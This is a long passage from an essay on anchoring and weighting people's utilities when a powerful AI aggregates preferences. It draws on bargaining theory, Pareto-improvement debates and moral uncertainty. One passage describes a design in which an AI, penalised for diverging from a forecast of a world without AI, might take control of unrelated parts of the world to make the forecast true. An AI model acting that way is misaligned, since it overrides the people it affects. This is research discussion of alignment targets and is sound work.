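So we need to know where the default is, and people disagree about that. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Armstrong's examples, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a firm in a declining industry wants to cut pay, the union's default is the established wage and the management's is a profitable company. If two people would both die without trading food for water, it isn't clear that death can be the default, since neither would ever let it happen. Armstrong's later post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* uses the Cold War as a case with no clear default, where extortion and hard bargaining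 became essentially the same thing.

He concludes that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. This favors the status quo because it is the most visible candidate. But the argument works best for repeated dealings. If an AI divides up the future only once, people can't adjust later, and a mistaken default permanently changes what they get.

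Philosophers who write about coercion have found cases where the status quo gives the wrong answer. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) recounts Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before, yet is making a poorer offer and not a threat. In an older and more troubling example from Robert Nozick, a slave owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Someone who sets zero at the status quo would count a day without a beating as a gain for which the owner may demand something in return, and the slave's freedom as a loss to the owner.

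A commenter on Armstrong's extortion post suggested a way to distinguish extortion from trade without referring to the status quo. The target of extortion benefits from being known never to give in, whereas the target of a trade offer benefits from being known to be willing to deal. This test classifies the racketeer and the supplier correctly, but it requires working out what people would have done if they had held different beliefs about each other, which is much harder than looking at the present.

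### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong's rule, the mutual worth solution, builds on the default. He illustrates it with a meeting between the New Republic, which commands the resources of a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. If each side's utility were scaled from its worst outcome to its best, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to satisfying the slug. The Republic would never accept this, and since it represents countless individuals, it is hard to see why it should.

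The rule sets each side's 0 at the default, where each side keeps what it brought, and each side's 1 at the outcome it would choose if it also controlled all the other side's decisions. It then selects the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. In effect, each side's unit is the most it could gain from controlling the other side's decisions. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* similarly describes most normalization methods as measuring how much utility a player would give up to switch from one outcome to another.

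Suppose the Republic can produce a trillion leaves and, for both sides, each leaf is worth as much as the last. Control over the slug would bring the Republic one more leaf, so the distance from 0 to 1 on the Republic's scale is one leaf. Control over the Republic would bring the slug a trillion leaves, so the distance on the slug's scale is a trillion leaves. A leaf for the Republic therefore counts a trillion times as much as a leaf for the slug. Armstrong welcomes this, because the weights now reflect the difference in power.

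The sum is then largest when the slug hands over its leaf, because the Republic's score rises from 0 to 1 and the slug's falls by only a trillionth. One commenter predicted that the slug would soon lose its leaf unless losing it were worse for the slug than missing out on the galaxy. Armstrong replied that the slug could easily have preferences under which it got two leaves. That is possible if the two sides value different things, but the default alone doesn't protect the slug.

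Armstrong acknowledges that his rule can leave someone below the default. Suppose the only alternative to the default is worth 1/2 to one side and −1/4 to the other. The rule chooses it because the sum, 1/4, is higher than the default's 0, and the second side loses. He gives two reasons to accept this. First, nobody can lose more, on their own scale, than the most they could have won. Second, somebody equally likely to be on either side of such deals would gain 1/8 on average from each, but would gain nothing under a rule that forbids losses.

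The second reason resembles Pivato's argument for the normalized sum and shares its weakness, since it assumes that people can expect to be on each side equally often. Commenters objected that most people have a rough idea of whether they are stronger or weaker than those they deal with. One of them, Wei Dai, gave an example in which a small difference determines who gets everything. Restated in coins, one person has 101 and another has 100, and both value every coin equally. The richer person can gain only 100 coins, while the poorer one can gain 101, so each coin counts for slightly more with the richer person, who gets all 201. If the poorer person had started with 102, that person would have received all the coins instead.

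Another commenter noticed that this forces the richer person to refuse some offers that would give both people more coins. Suppose somebody offers the richer person 10 extra coins on the condition that the poorer one gets 12. The richer person would then have 111 coins against 112, and would lose all 111 in the bargain that follows.

Armstrong notes that his rule can be combined with a ban on losses. In the coin example, no coins would then change hands, because every transfer hurts somebody. The ban, rather than the choice of zero, guarantees that nobody ends up worse off, so a sum of utilities needs it even when zero is set at the status quo.

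### Little left to gain, and a long way to go

Wei Dai's other example shows how the status quo anchor favours people who want little more than they have. Two people each own one unit of a resource. The first values every unit equally. The second values anything beyond the first unit only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Each person's utility is weighted by the inverse of the most they could gain, so the first, who could gain 1, has a weight of 1, and the second, who could gain 0.1, has a weight of 10. Moving 0.9 units to the second person lowers the first person's weighted utility by 0.9 and raises the second's by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The transfer increases the sum, so the person who hardly wanted more gets nine tenths of what the other had. A commenter added that, if everyone used this rule, people would benefit from making themselves care very little about things outside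 their control.

A person's weight grows without limit as their present utility approaches their best. Suppose that Cleo joins Ana and Ben, and that her present utility is 9.99 and her best is 10. Her distance is 0.01, so each of her units counts a thousand times as much as one of theirs. If plan Y lowered her utility by 0.02, a loss she might barely notice, it would score −2 with her and lose to the status quo, although Ana and Ben together give it 1.4. As her present utility approached 10, even the smallest loss to her would be enough to defeat a plan, and at 10 the formula would divide by zero.

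Banning losses solves the problem for someone who is exactly at their best outcome. Cleo can veto any plan that hurts her, so every remaining plan leaves her at 10 and we can drop her from the calculation. We also have to drop her from the Nash product, because her gain of 0 would make every product 0. But if she starts at 9.99, she has the veto and still has the enormous weight.

People who are badly off have the opposite problem. Suppose Rosa earns $81,000 and Sam earns $25,000. Either could earn anything from nothing to $100,000, and both have a utility equal to the square root of their income in thousands. Rosa's utility is then 9, Sam's is 5, and the maximum is 10. An extra $1,000 raises Sam's utility about 1.8 times as much as Rosa's. With the worst outcome as zero, the distance from zero to the best outcome is 10 for both, so Sam's raise also counts about 1.8 times as much. With the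 status quo as zero, that distance is 1 for Rosa and 5 for Sam. Rosa's raise now counts almost three times as much as Sam's, because each person's gain is divided by their distance.

The scale also has no lower limit. This protected Ben from the 15% risk, but it helps anyone with a strong enough aversion, whatever they are averse to. Suppose someone considers a plan sacrilege and would give up the status quo for a gamble between the plan and their best outcome only if the chance of the plan were below one in a thousand. The plan then scores −999 for that person, which outweighs the gains of 998 other people who would all go from the status quo to their best outcomes. On a scale from worst to best, the plan could never lower that person's score by more than 1.

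### Which status quo, when somebody is building a powerful AI

The present has the advantage of being observable, but a decision about a powerful AI concerns decades or centuries to come. "Status quo" could mean today's world frozen in place, the future without the AI, or the future in which a rival builds one instead. These can differ a great deal. For example, in a future without AI, Ana might do a little better than today while Ben's health fails, and the most likely rival might share Ben's values but not Ana's.

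| Zero at | Utility at zero (Ana, Ben) | Distance to best outcome | Weights, Ana to Ben | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world, frozen | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 1 to 1 | Y |
| Future without a powerful AI | 2, −4 | 8, 14 | 1.75 to 1 | X |
| Future with the rival's AI | −6, 4 | 16, 6 | 1 to 2.7 | Y |

Whether a plan keeps the promise to make both people better off also depends on the baseline. Both plans leave both people better off than in the frozen world or the future without AI, but X leaves Ben worse off than in the rival's future, because it gives him 3 and the rival would give him 4.

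The frozen world is the only one of the three that people know from experience, but nobody can have it, because people age and resources run out. If it is the zero, an AI that kept an old woman as healthy as she is today would add nothing to her utility, though she might value that above everything else. If the zero is instead the future without AI, preventing decline counts as a gain, but that future is a forecast, so the zero is no longer observable.

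The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) uses a forecast of this kind in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). In his design, an AI's plans lose points for diverging from "the status quo (in which no powerful AI systems take any actions)". He notes that this could give the AI a reason to control unrelated parts of the world so that the forecast comes true. His remedy is to make the AI so uncertain about what people will do that the best way to stay close to the status quo is to leave them alone. A commenter asked how he would define divergence, since almost anything the AI does to achieve its goals will have side effects on the future. Using the forecast as a zero raises the same difficulty, because everyone's weight would depend on a model of a world that never comes about.

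If the people building the AI have competitors, the future a rival would bring about may be the most realistic of the three. It is also the furthest from the status quo in the ordinary sense. It depends on what others would do if this project stopped, so it is in effect a no-agreement outcome.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

davidad also relies on a baseline without AI for a moral purpose. The list's thirteenth problem concerns "pivotal processes", meaning uses of AI that change the world's course decisively. According to davidad, we are obliged to propose ones that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both by the citizens' own lights and in terms of well-being. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The post itself doesn't require every plan to be one. The stricter version appears in his reply to a comment,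 where he explains that a participant chosen by lot would decide which Pareto improvement to carry out, and that "no superintelligence" is the baseline for judging what counts as one.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg objects that no plan could pass this test because, among billions of people, anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, makes things worse for somebody.

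His argument in the comments needs only two people. One is a zealot who believes that a being as powerful as this AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. The zealot considers a future in the hands of an unethical AI worse than a future with no AI, whatever else that future brings. The other person is a heretic who strongly objects to punishment. If the AI punishes the heretic, the heretic is worse off than with no AI. If it doesn't, the zealot is worse off, even if the AI does nothing at all, because the zealot believes an AI that could punish heretics is neglecting its duty by not doing so.

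Economists often discuss Pareto improvements without meeting this problem. Cederborg's explanation is that they leave such people out without saying so. For example, economists don't reject a tax reform because someone objects to it improving the lives of heretics. But if an AI gave everyone a veto based on everything they care about, these preferences would count.

One commenter replied that the zealot might accept a deal. Suppose that nine heretics and one zealot have a cake each, and that a machine can make 20 more. The zealot's utility goes up by 1 for each cake he gets and down by 1 for each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic gets one new cake and the zealot gets 11, his utility rises by 11 − 9 = 2 and everyone is better off. The commenter admitted that this isn't especially fair, but argued that such deals exist whenever the gains from cooperation exceed people's desire to harm each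 other. Zealots and heretics already trade, so the gains are probably large enough in most cases.

Cederborg answered that no offer would win over his zealot. The commenter then suggested that people might give up such views if they knew more and had reflected longer, or that the AI could avoid the objection by creating many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which would decide the world's fate. At that stage the commenter put the chance that no Pareto improvement exists at about 20%. After more discussion, the commenter accepted Cederborg's argument as it applies to davidad's baseline and proposed a different baseline, the future in which the AI exists but does nothing. The zealot could then no longer object to the AI's existence, since the AI would exist either way.

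Cederborg responded with a second zealot, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This zealot considers the idle AI harmless but finds an AI that acts without punishing heretics intolerable, so the set of Pareto improvements is empty again. The commenter found this zealot less convincing, but conceded that a wish to see others suffer makes Pareto improvements unlikely. They cited survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. However, people can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, and Cederborg's argument requires people who would reject any offer in exchange for forgoing the punishment.

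The argument works without hatred. When the commenter proposed ignoring objections that rest on wanting others to be worse off, Cederborg described two admirers of ancient Egypt. Builders once used the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. One admirer believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple must do so, and the other believes the same of the newer one. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, but both temples need the same stones. If each admirer regards an AI that fails in this duty as worse than no AI, no plan can satisfy both.

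Nobody has shown that any two people hold absolute and incompatible views on what a powerful AI must do, but it would be surprising if no two among eight billion did. Such zealots also create a problem for the normalized sum. For a zealot, every future with the AI is worse than the baseline, so the upper anchor lies below the lower one. If the baseline is 0 and the best outcome the AI could produce has a utility of −1, the formula gives that outcome a score of 1 and an outcome with a utility of −5 a score of 5, so the AI would count the zealot's preferences in reverse.

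The objection doesn't apply to davidad's post as worded, because a plan can be as close as possible to a Pareto improvement even if no plan is one. But somebody then has to judge whether a small loss to many people is closer to a Pareto improvement than a large loss to one person, and that requires weights.

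## The case for the no-agreement outcome as zero

Ana and Ben can each refuse a deal. If either does, Ana ends up at −2 and Ben at −8, so neither has a reason to sign anything that would leave them worse off than that. Bargaining theorists therefore don't count what Ana would have without Ben's consent as a gain from the deal, since Ben doesn't give it to her. Ana and Ben create an improvement over no agreement by making a deal, and they have to divide only that improvement.

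Refusals of this kind also appear when language models negotiate. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another put a single offer to the vote, and any vote against it gave every group its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 offers that would have helped everyone. Each of the other 83 would have taken points from one group, and that group's representative always voted no. In an earlier study that Ali reports, a majority was enough to pass an offer, and 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense.

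Each party can refuse a plan that is worse for it than no agreement. This power sets a floor on acceptable plans, but treating that floor as the zero of the utility scale requires a further argument. X and Y are both better than no agreement for Ana and for Ben, so the floor rules out neither plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also mention that a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

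A 1930 idea of the economist Frederik Zeuthen shows why. Suppose Ana insists on X and Ben on Y, and each considers how large a risk of breakdown is worth taking to get their own way. Ana would rather hold out for X than accept Y as long as the risk is below 50%, because at 50% a gamble between 10 and −2 is worth 4 to her, the same as Y. Ben would hold out for Y only up to a risk of 39%, so he should give way first, which leads to X. If a breakdown merely returned them to the status quo, the limits would be 60% for Ana and 70% for Ben, and Ana would give way. These percentages don't depend on either person's units, and the comparison always favors the plan with the larger Nash product.

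This is plausible as a prediction about two tough negotiators. To call the result fair, we also have to believe that people are entitled to whatever they would have without a deal, which is harder to accept if Ana could have arranged Ben's losses herself.

### Nash's axioms and the one that Kalai and Smorodinsky changed

Nash takes the feasible set and the disagreement point as given, and requires four things of a rule that picks an outcome.

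- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: this is the same as Dhillon and Mertens's invariance axiom.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the rule did not pick doesn't change its choice, as long as the disagreement point stays where it was. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different requirement.)

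Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. If we choose units as before, both people gain 1 at the outcome with the largest product of gains, and no feasible outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. If every pair of gains up to that total were feasible, the situation would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would require a gain of 1 for each person. By independence, removing the outcomes that aren't actually feasible doesn't change this choice. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the axioms still lead to the same solution if efficiency is replaced with the requirement that everyone do strictly better than without a deal.

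The disagreement point is an input to the four axioms, and none of them justifies setting it at the no-agreement outcome. If somebody entered the horror instead, the same axioms would hold and would select X for certain. The case for using the no-agreement outcome as zero therefore rests on the power to refuse an agreement, because the axioms only determine what to do once we have accepted that zero.

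Independence is the most disputed of the four. Suppose two business partners measure their utilities from 0 at no deal to 1 at their best outcome. They can choose a plan worth 1 to the first partner and 0 to the second, a plan worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, a compromise worth 0.75 to each, or any lottery among these. The Nash solution is the compromise. Then a new plan becomes available, worth 1 to the first partner and 0.7 to the second. Whatever the first partner gets, the second can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new plan, and the second partner's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

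Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the other three axioms and replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that a person not end up worse off when more outcomes become feasible and nobody else's best possible outcome improves. With two people, each then gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Here both partners would get 0.77, through a lottery that usually selects the new plan.

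*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* still prefers the Nash solution, partly because of how bargaining rules treat shared goals. Suppose three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the shared goal, as if only one player held it, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds.

Both rules favor people who are less afraid of a breakdown. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with a pie that two people lose if they can't agree. One values every slice equally, while the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the share. The cautious person gets a third of the pie under Nash and 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but only a quarter under the normalized sum.

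One could also measure down from each side's ideal instead of up from no agreement. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide savings of $5 million. The larger company asked for 80%, because money meant so little to it that it needed more to be equally pleased. His side replied that if money meant so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%. The first proposal roughly equalizes gains over no deal, and the second roughly equalizes sacrifices from each side's ideal. Nalebuff finds it hard to justify either perspective over the other, though he grants that no agreement is always possible, whereas the two sides usually can't both have their ideal.

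Measuring gains and measuring sacrifices lead to the same choice under the normalized sum and Kalai–Smorodinsky, since a gain of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 is also a sacrifice of 0.4. Under Nash's axioms, the choices can differ. In Nalebuff's example, Bea would like a whole serving of broccoli and Abe is full after two thirds. Nash's axioms give each of them half a serving when applied to gains, but a third to Abe and two thirds to Bea when applied to sacrifices.

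### A sum that starts from no agreement

Peitler also sets zero at no agreement but arrives at a sum of utilities rather than the Nash product. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution prescribes a coin toss, but an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can't prefer the toss to both direct allocations.

The "no benefit of randomization" axiom makes this a general requirement. An outcome that is among the best without lotteries must still be among the best when lotteries become possible. The convexity axiom states that if two outcomes are among the best, any available lottery between them is too. Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance, and weaker versions of Nash's other two axioms. Weak symmetry requires that, in a symmetric situation, swapping the two people's gains in a best outcome gives another best outcome. Weak independence applies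 only if removing outcomes leaves everyone's highest possible utility unchanged.

The only rule that satisfies all six axioms is the normalized sum with 0 at disagreement and 1 at each person's best outcome. The proof for two people starts with a situation that has only two efficient outcomes. One is worth 1 to the first person and 0.4 to the second, and the other reverses these values. By weak symmetry, both are best. When lotteries become possible, the first two axioms keep both outcomes among the best and add every lottery between them. These all lie on the line where the two values total 1.4, so the rule is indifferent between outcomes on that line. Any other situation with the same best values and a largest total of 1.4 lies on or below the line, and weak independence selects the points on it. The same argument works for other totals.

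People who think a coin toss is fairer can reject the first axiom. Peitler replies that tosses appeal to us for reasons that don't conflict with it: people may enjoy having had a chance, a toss is a natural way to break ties, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favorite. None of these is a reason to prefer a toss held in secret by an unbiased arbitrator. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. But courts and arbitrators usually have evidence about who is right, so this figure is weak evidence about cases where both claims are equally good.

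The theorem admits only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than no agreement, so it assumes the floor rather than deriving it. Even with the floor, maximizing the sum can leave someone with nothing. If two people value every cent equally and would get nothing without a deal, every division of a dollar has the same total, including one that gives the whole dollar to one of them. The other person would then be indifferent between signing and refusing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give both people something whenever that is possible. Peitler also designs a negotiating procedure that leads to outcomes that maximize the sum, but it has to exclude those in which somebody gains nothing.

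### Whether everyone does better than without a deal

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein considers agents too far apart ever to affect one another. Each cares about what happens elsewhere and treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents cooperate too. Nobody can enforce the arrangement, so an agent that expects to lose by it will not take part. Treutlein first shows that if the agents' contributions to everyone's utility add together, and small adjustments are always possible, the agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities to reach an efficient outcome. One proposal was to find the weights by normalizing everyone's utilities in advance.

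Treutlein objects that this can make a player accept a loss and get nothing in return. In his example, the compromise gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of −1 and 3 instead of 0 each. Player 2's favorite action is already the best one for player 1, so player 2 has nothing to offer, and player 1 would do better by staying out. Not knowing much about the other players doesn't solve the problem, because a player will still have some expectation about whether they would gain from the arrangement. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome with a bargaining rule and then deriving the weights from it.

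He suspects, but does not work out, that similar trouble can arise with any method that normalizes first. The objection is decisive against any such method if participation is voluntary and there is no floor. It is weaker against Peitler's version, which excludes losses before it normalizes. In the example, that would leave only the outcome in which both players do what they would have done anyway. Even then, a participant might gain nothing, and so be indifferent about joining.

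The argument also depends on whether people can stay out. Citizens can't opt out of living in a world that a powerful AI has reshaped. Guaranteeing that they do at least as well as they would without the AI may be a good moral rule, but it no longer follows from what rational people would agree to join.

### Deadlock, breakdown and outside options

Even in an ordinary wage dispute, "no agreement" can mean several outcomes. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce $100 a day together, and both value every dollar equally. During a strike, the worker gets $20 a day in strike pay and the firm earns nothing. If the talks fail for good, the worker lives on benefits of $10 a day and the firm rents out its machines for $30 a day. The worker could also leave at any time for another job at $50 a day, and the firm would earn nothing. The Nash solution divides the gains over the zero equally.

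| Zero at | Without a deal (worker, firm) | Worker's share of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Income during the deadlock | $20, $0 | $60 |
| Result of a final breakdown | $10, $30 | $40 |
| The worker's other job | $50, $0 | $75 |

The right zero depends on what pushes the two sides to settle. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, they take turns making offers. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reports that Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that if every refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks, the result approaches the Nash solution as that risk shrinks. With a 1% risk, a refusal costs the worker 1% of the difference between the expected wage and $10, and costs the firm 1% of the difference between its expected share and $30. The side with more to lose concedes until the two differences are equal, at a wage of $40. The economist Rasmusen gives the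 same intuition for a related model, in which whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and has less incentive to be tough.

If the talks can't break down and the two sides settle only because waiting hurts them, refusing an offer means another day of the strike. The offer should then be compared with what the two sides get during the strike, $20 and $0. If both are equally impatient, the wage is $60.

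The other job works differently, because the worker has to choose it. When the firm offers $60, a threat to leave for $50 isn't believable, so the job has no effect on the wage. If it paid $70, the firm would have to offer $70, but no more. Such an outside option sets a floor on the wage but doesn't move the zero. This weakens the simplest argument for the no-agreement anchor, because the worker has no reason to accept less than $50, yet measuring the gains from $50 would be a mistake.

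Negotiations over a powerful AI could involve all three. Development might pause while governments talk, one of them might build its own system if the talks failed, and a small country might be free to join a rival project at any time. A model can also use more than one reference point. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, drop symmetry and let the result depend on both the status quo and the threat point, but they get a class of solutions and no simple formula.

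Having more parties complicates this further, because the standard model assumes that either everybody agrees or the talks fail completely. If Ben were one of a thousand participants, the other 999 might go ahead without him, which could be better or worse for him than the talks failing completely.

### When nobody is negotiating

An AI that combines people's preferences may never ask them to negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a similar case, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right and treats the theories as bargainers. Since theories don't really bargain, no fact settles what would happen if they disagreed. The authors therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible decisions. Their candidates, together with others from bargaining theory, are:

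- the anti-utopia point, using either all feasible outcomes or only those on the Pareto frontier;
- the random-dictator point, where a lottery decides whose favorite outcome happens (for moral theories, the chances match how likely the person thinks each theory is to be right);
- an outside default, such as doing nothing;
- guaranteed payoffs, the most that each party could secure whatever the others did;
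- a Nash equilibrium, in which each party pursues its own goals and none could do better by changing only its own action;
- an equal split of the resources.

For Ana and Ben, we can calculate the first three. "Doing nothing" here means that the status quo continues.

| Zero at | Utility at zero (Ana, Ben) | Weights, Ana to Ben | Normalized sum | Nash: chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all feasible outcomes | −10, −90 | 5 to 1 | X | 100% |
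| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 4, 3 | 7 to 6 | Tie | 50% |
| Random dictator | 7, 6.5 | 7 to 6 | Tie | 50% |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | 1 to 1 | Y | 38% |

The ties occur because only two plans are on the frontier and each is one person's favorite. If zero is set at each person's worst value on the frontier, X scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and Y scores the reverse.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to set the zero using only options on the frontier. In their example, Abdullah awards charitable grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism are worth 20 on the first view and 0 on the second, and eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans is worth 15 and 9. If he finds the views equally likely, both the Nash solution and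 the normalized sum choose the disease program. Then he receives an application to inject rats with random chemicals, which is worth −50 and 0. Nobody would fund this, because cash transfers are better on both views. But if the zero is the worst of all the proposals, adding this one switches both rules to cash transfers. If the zero is the worst on the frontier, both rules still choose the disease program.

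Calculating guaranteed payoffs or Nash equilibria requires a list of what each party could do alone, which people's preferences don't supply. There may also be several equilibria. Treutlein finds that two players who cooperate can harm a third so much that every agreement either leaves somebody no better off than in the equilibrium or gives some subgroup a reason to leave. If each player instead chooses its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position, the resulting agreement can be worse for somebody than the equilibrium.

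One could instead choose the zero and the solution together. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, characterizes a rule that does this by maximizing the Nash product. If any of Ana and Ben's five outcomes could serve as either, the rule would select X as the solution and the horror as the reference point. Without a real fallback to fix the zero, this approach sets it at the worst outcome again.

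Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, treat each moral theory as owning a share of the person's resources that matches how likely the person thinks the theory is to be right. Without a deal, each theory's representative spends its share as it likes. Suppose Jane thinks two theories are equally likely to be right, one that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If half her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the effects cancel out, and the result is no better than doing nothing by both theories' standards. Both rank giving everything to malaria prevention higher, so the Nash solution selects it.

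If the choice can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket. In one example, a person can save ten giraffes or twenty canaries from a flood, or do nothing, in which case some of each survive. A fair lottery between the two rescues is worth 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other, but doing nothing is worth 16 and 8, so the theories' representatives agree to do nothing. Sometimes they can't agree, and if one theory, with a 10% chance of being right, recommends pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. One author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so the paper also offers a version that follows the most likely winner.

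With shares of this kind, nobody can change the zero by adding a terrible option. But for Ana and Ben, we would first have to decide what each owns. An equal split might be a fair answer, though neither could bring it about by refusing a deal, so we would have to justify it separately.

Some recent work applies bargaining theory to AI systems that serve several people. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models that learn from their own outputs after people with different preferences have selected among them. If the preferences are far enough apart, each group's share of the output approaches its weight in the selection. This maximizes a weighted Nash product if utility is proportional to that share and each group's zero is a model that produces nothing it likes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead uses an upper anchor,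 comparing each group's welfare with the best that a fixed lottery could achieve for that group. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), which covers both people and language models acting for them, likewise uses each party's distance from its preferred state. In other papers, the bargainers are parts of a single system. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a convention for training a model on several tasks, in which disagreement means leaving the model's parameters unchanged. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) sets the disagreement point at the losses in a competitive equilibrium between training objectives. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for an answer among its sentences with a Nash-style formula that subtracts no disagreement utility.

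## How a powerful AI stretches the worst case until it decides the weights

The proposal to inject rats with random chemicals changed which of the other three grants Abdullah chose, although neither of his moral views gave him any reason to fund the rat proposal. It did so by changing the scales used to compare the two views. Each total below is the sum of an option's utilities on the two views, after dividing each by the difference in utility between that view's best and worst options. The totals leave out the constant that the lower anchor contributes.

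| Proposal | Utility if all creatures count | Utility if only humans count | Total without the rat proposal | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Rat injections | −50 | 0 | | −0.71 |

Without the rat proposal, both distances are 10. With it, the distance grows to 70 on the view that counts all creatures, so that view's weight falls to a seventh of what it was. This view prefers the disease program to cash by 5 points, and the other view prefers cash by 1 point. The disease program therefore wins as long as the distance on the all-creatures view is below 50, and at 70 cash wins. A rat proposal worth −29 would have kept that distance below 50 and left the choice unchanged.

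Adding the rat proposal also flips the Nash solution if we measure gains from the anti-utopia point. Without the proposal, that point is (10, 0), and the product of gains is 45 for the disease program and 0 for the other two. With it, the point is (−50, 0), and cash transfers beat the disease program by 600 to 585. The change is gradual here, because if the rat proposal is worth between −30 and −40, the Nash solution is a lottery between cash and the disease program.

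Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that Abdullah should choose as if nobody had sent in the fourth application. They propose, as a general principle, that adding or removing an option shouldn't change the choice if another option is at least as good as it for everyone and better for someone. They find this much harder to reject than Nash's independence axiom, which also covers options that somebody might reasonably want. They would apply their principle even to scales based on all conceivable options.

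Dhillon and Mertens begin with the opposing argument, that we learn how strong a preference is by comparing it with other things. In Pearce's example of the toys, deaths that nobody would choose showed how little one extra toy mattered. But each child's scale was extended to include the same thing, that child's own death, whereas the rat proposal extends only one view's scale. It shows that the rats matter more on that view than the choice between cash and disease eradication, but not whether that choice matters less on that view than on the other.

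The axioms for relative utilitarianism don't exclude this effect. Independence of redundant alternatives applies to added options that copy existing ones or compromise between them, but not to a new extreme. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) report errors in Dhillon's theorem based on Extended Pareto and don't know whether the theorem can be repaired. They prove a similar theorem, but only for a restricted set of preferences, with at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

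In their version, the rule is an exchange rate. Suppose a planner can move one percentage point of probability from Ana's best outcome to her worst, and in return move one from Ben's worst outcome to his best. Under relative utilitarianism, the planner is indifferent to this exchange. The rate stays at one for one however bad either person's worst outcome becomes.

### As the worst case deepens

Death limits how much people can hurt one another today. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe how advanced technology could remove this and other limits. It could produce mental states worse than any that human biology now allows, keep prisoners alive and in pain indefinitely, or heal victims so that they could be hurt again. They also expect that an AI with the right goals could prevent such things. But the worst-outcome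 anchor is set by the worst outcome the AI could bring about, even if it never would.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong describes the scale as running from a perfect dystopia to a perfect utopia, and says it is unclear why the dystopia should matter. A commenter objected that extremely remote possibilities would determine people's behavior, and that theories that assign no disutility to bad events would get overwhelming weight. Armstrong replied that the scale uses the expected result of the worst policy the agent could follow, not the worst thing that could conceivably happen. This is a good reply for someone choosing a charity, who has no policy that reliably leads to the dystopia, but a sufficiently powerful AI would have such a policy.

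Let T be how far a person's worst outcome lies below the status quo, and G how far their best outcome lies above it. The person's weight is then 1/(T + G). If T grows while G stays the same, G soon has almost no effect on the weight, and the ratio of two people's weights approaches the inverse of the ratio of their T values. In the table, Ben's T is always nine times Ana's, and both start with a G of 10.

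| Depth of the horror (Ana, Ben) | Weights, Ana to Ben | Weights if Ana's G were 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10, 90 | 5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 100, 900 | 8.3 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
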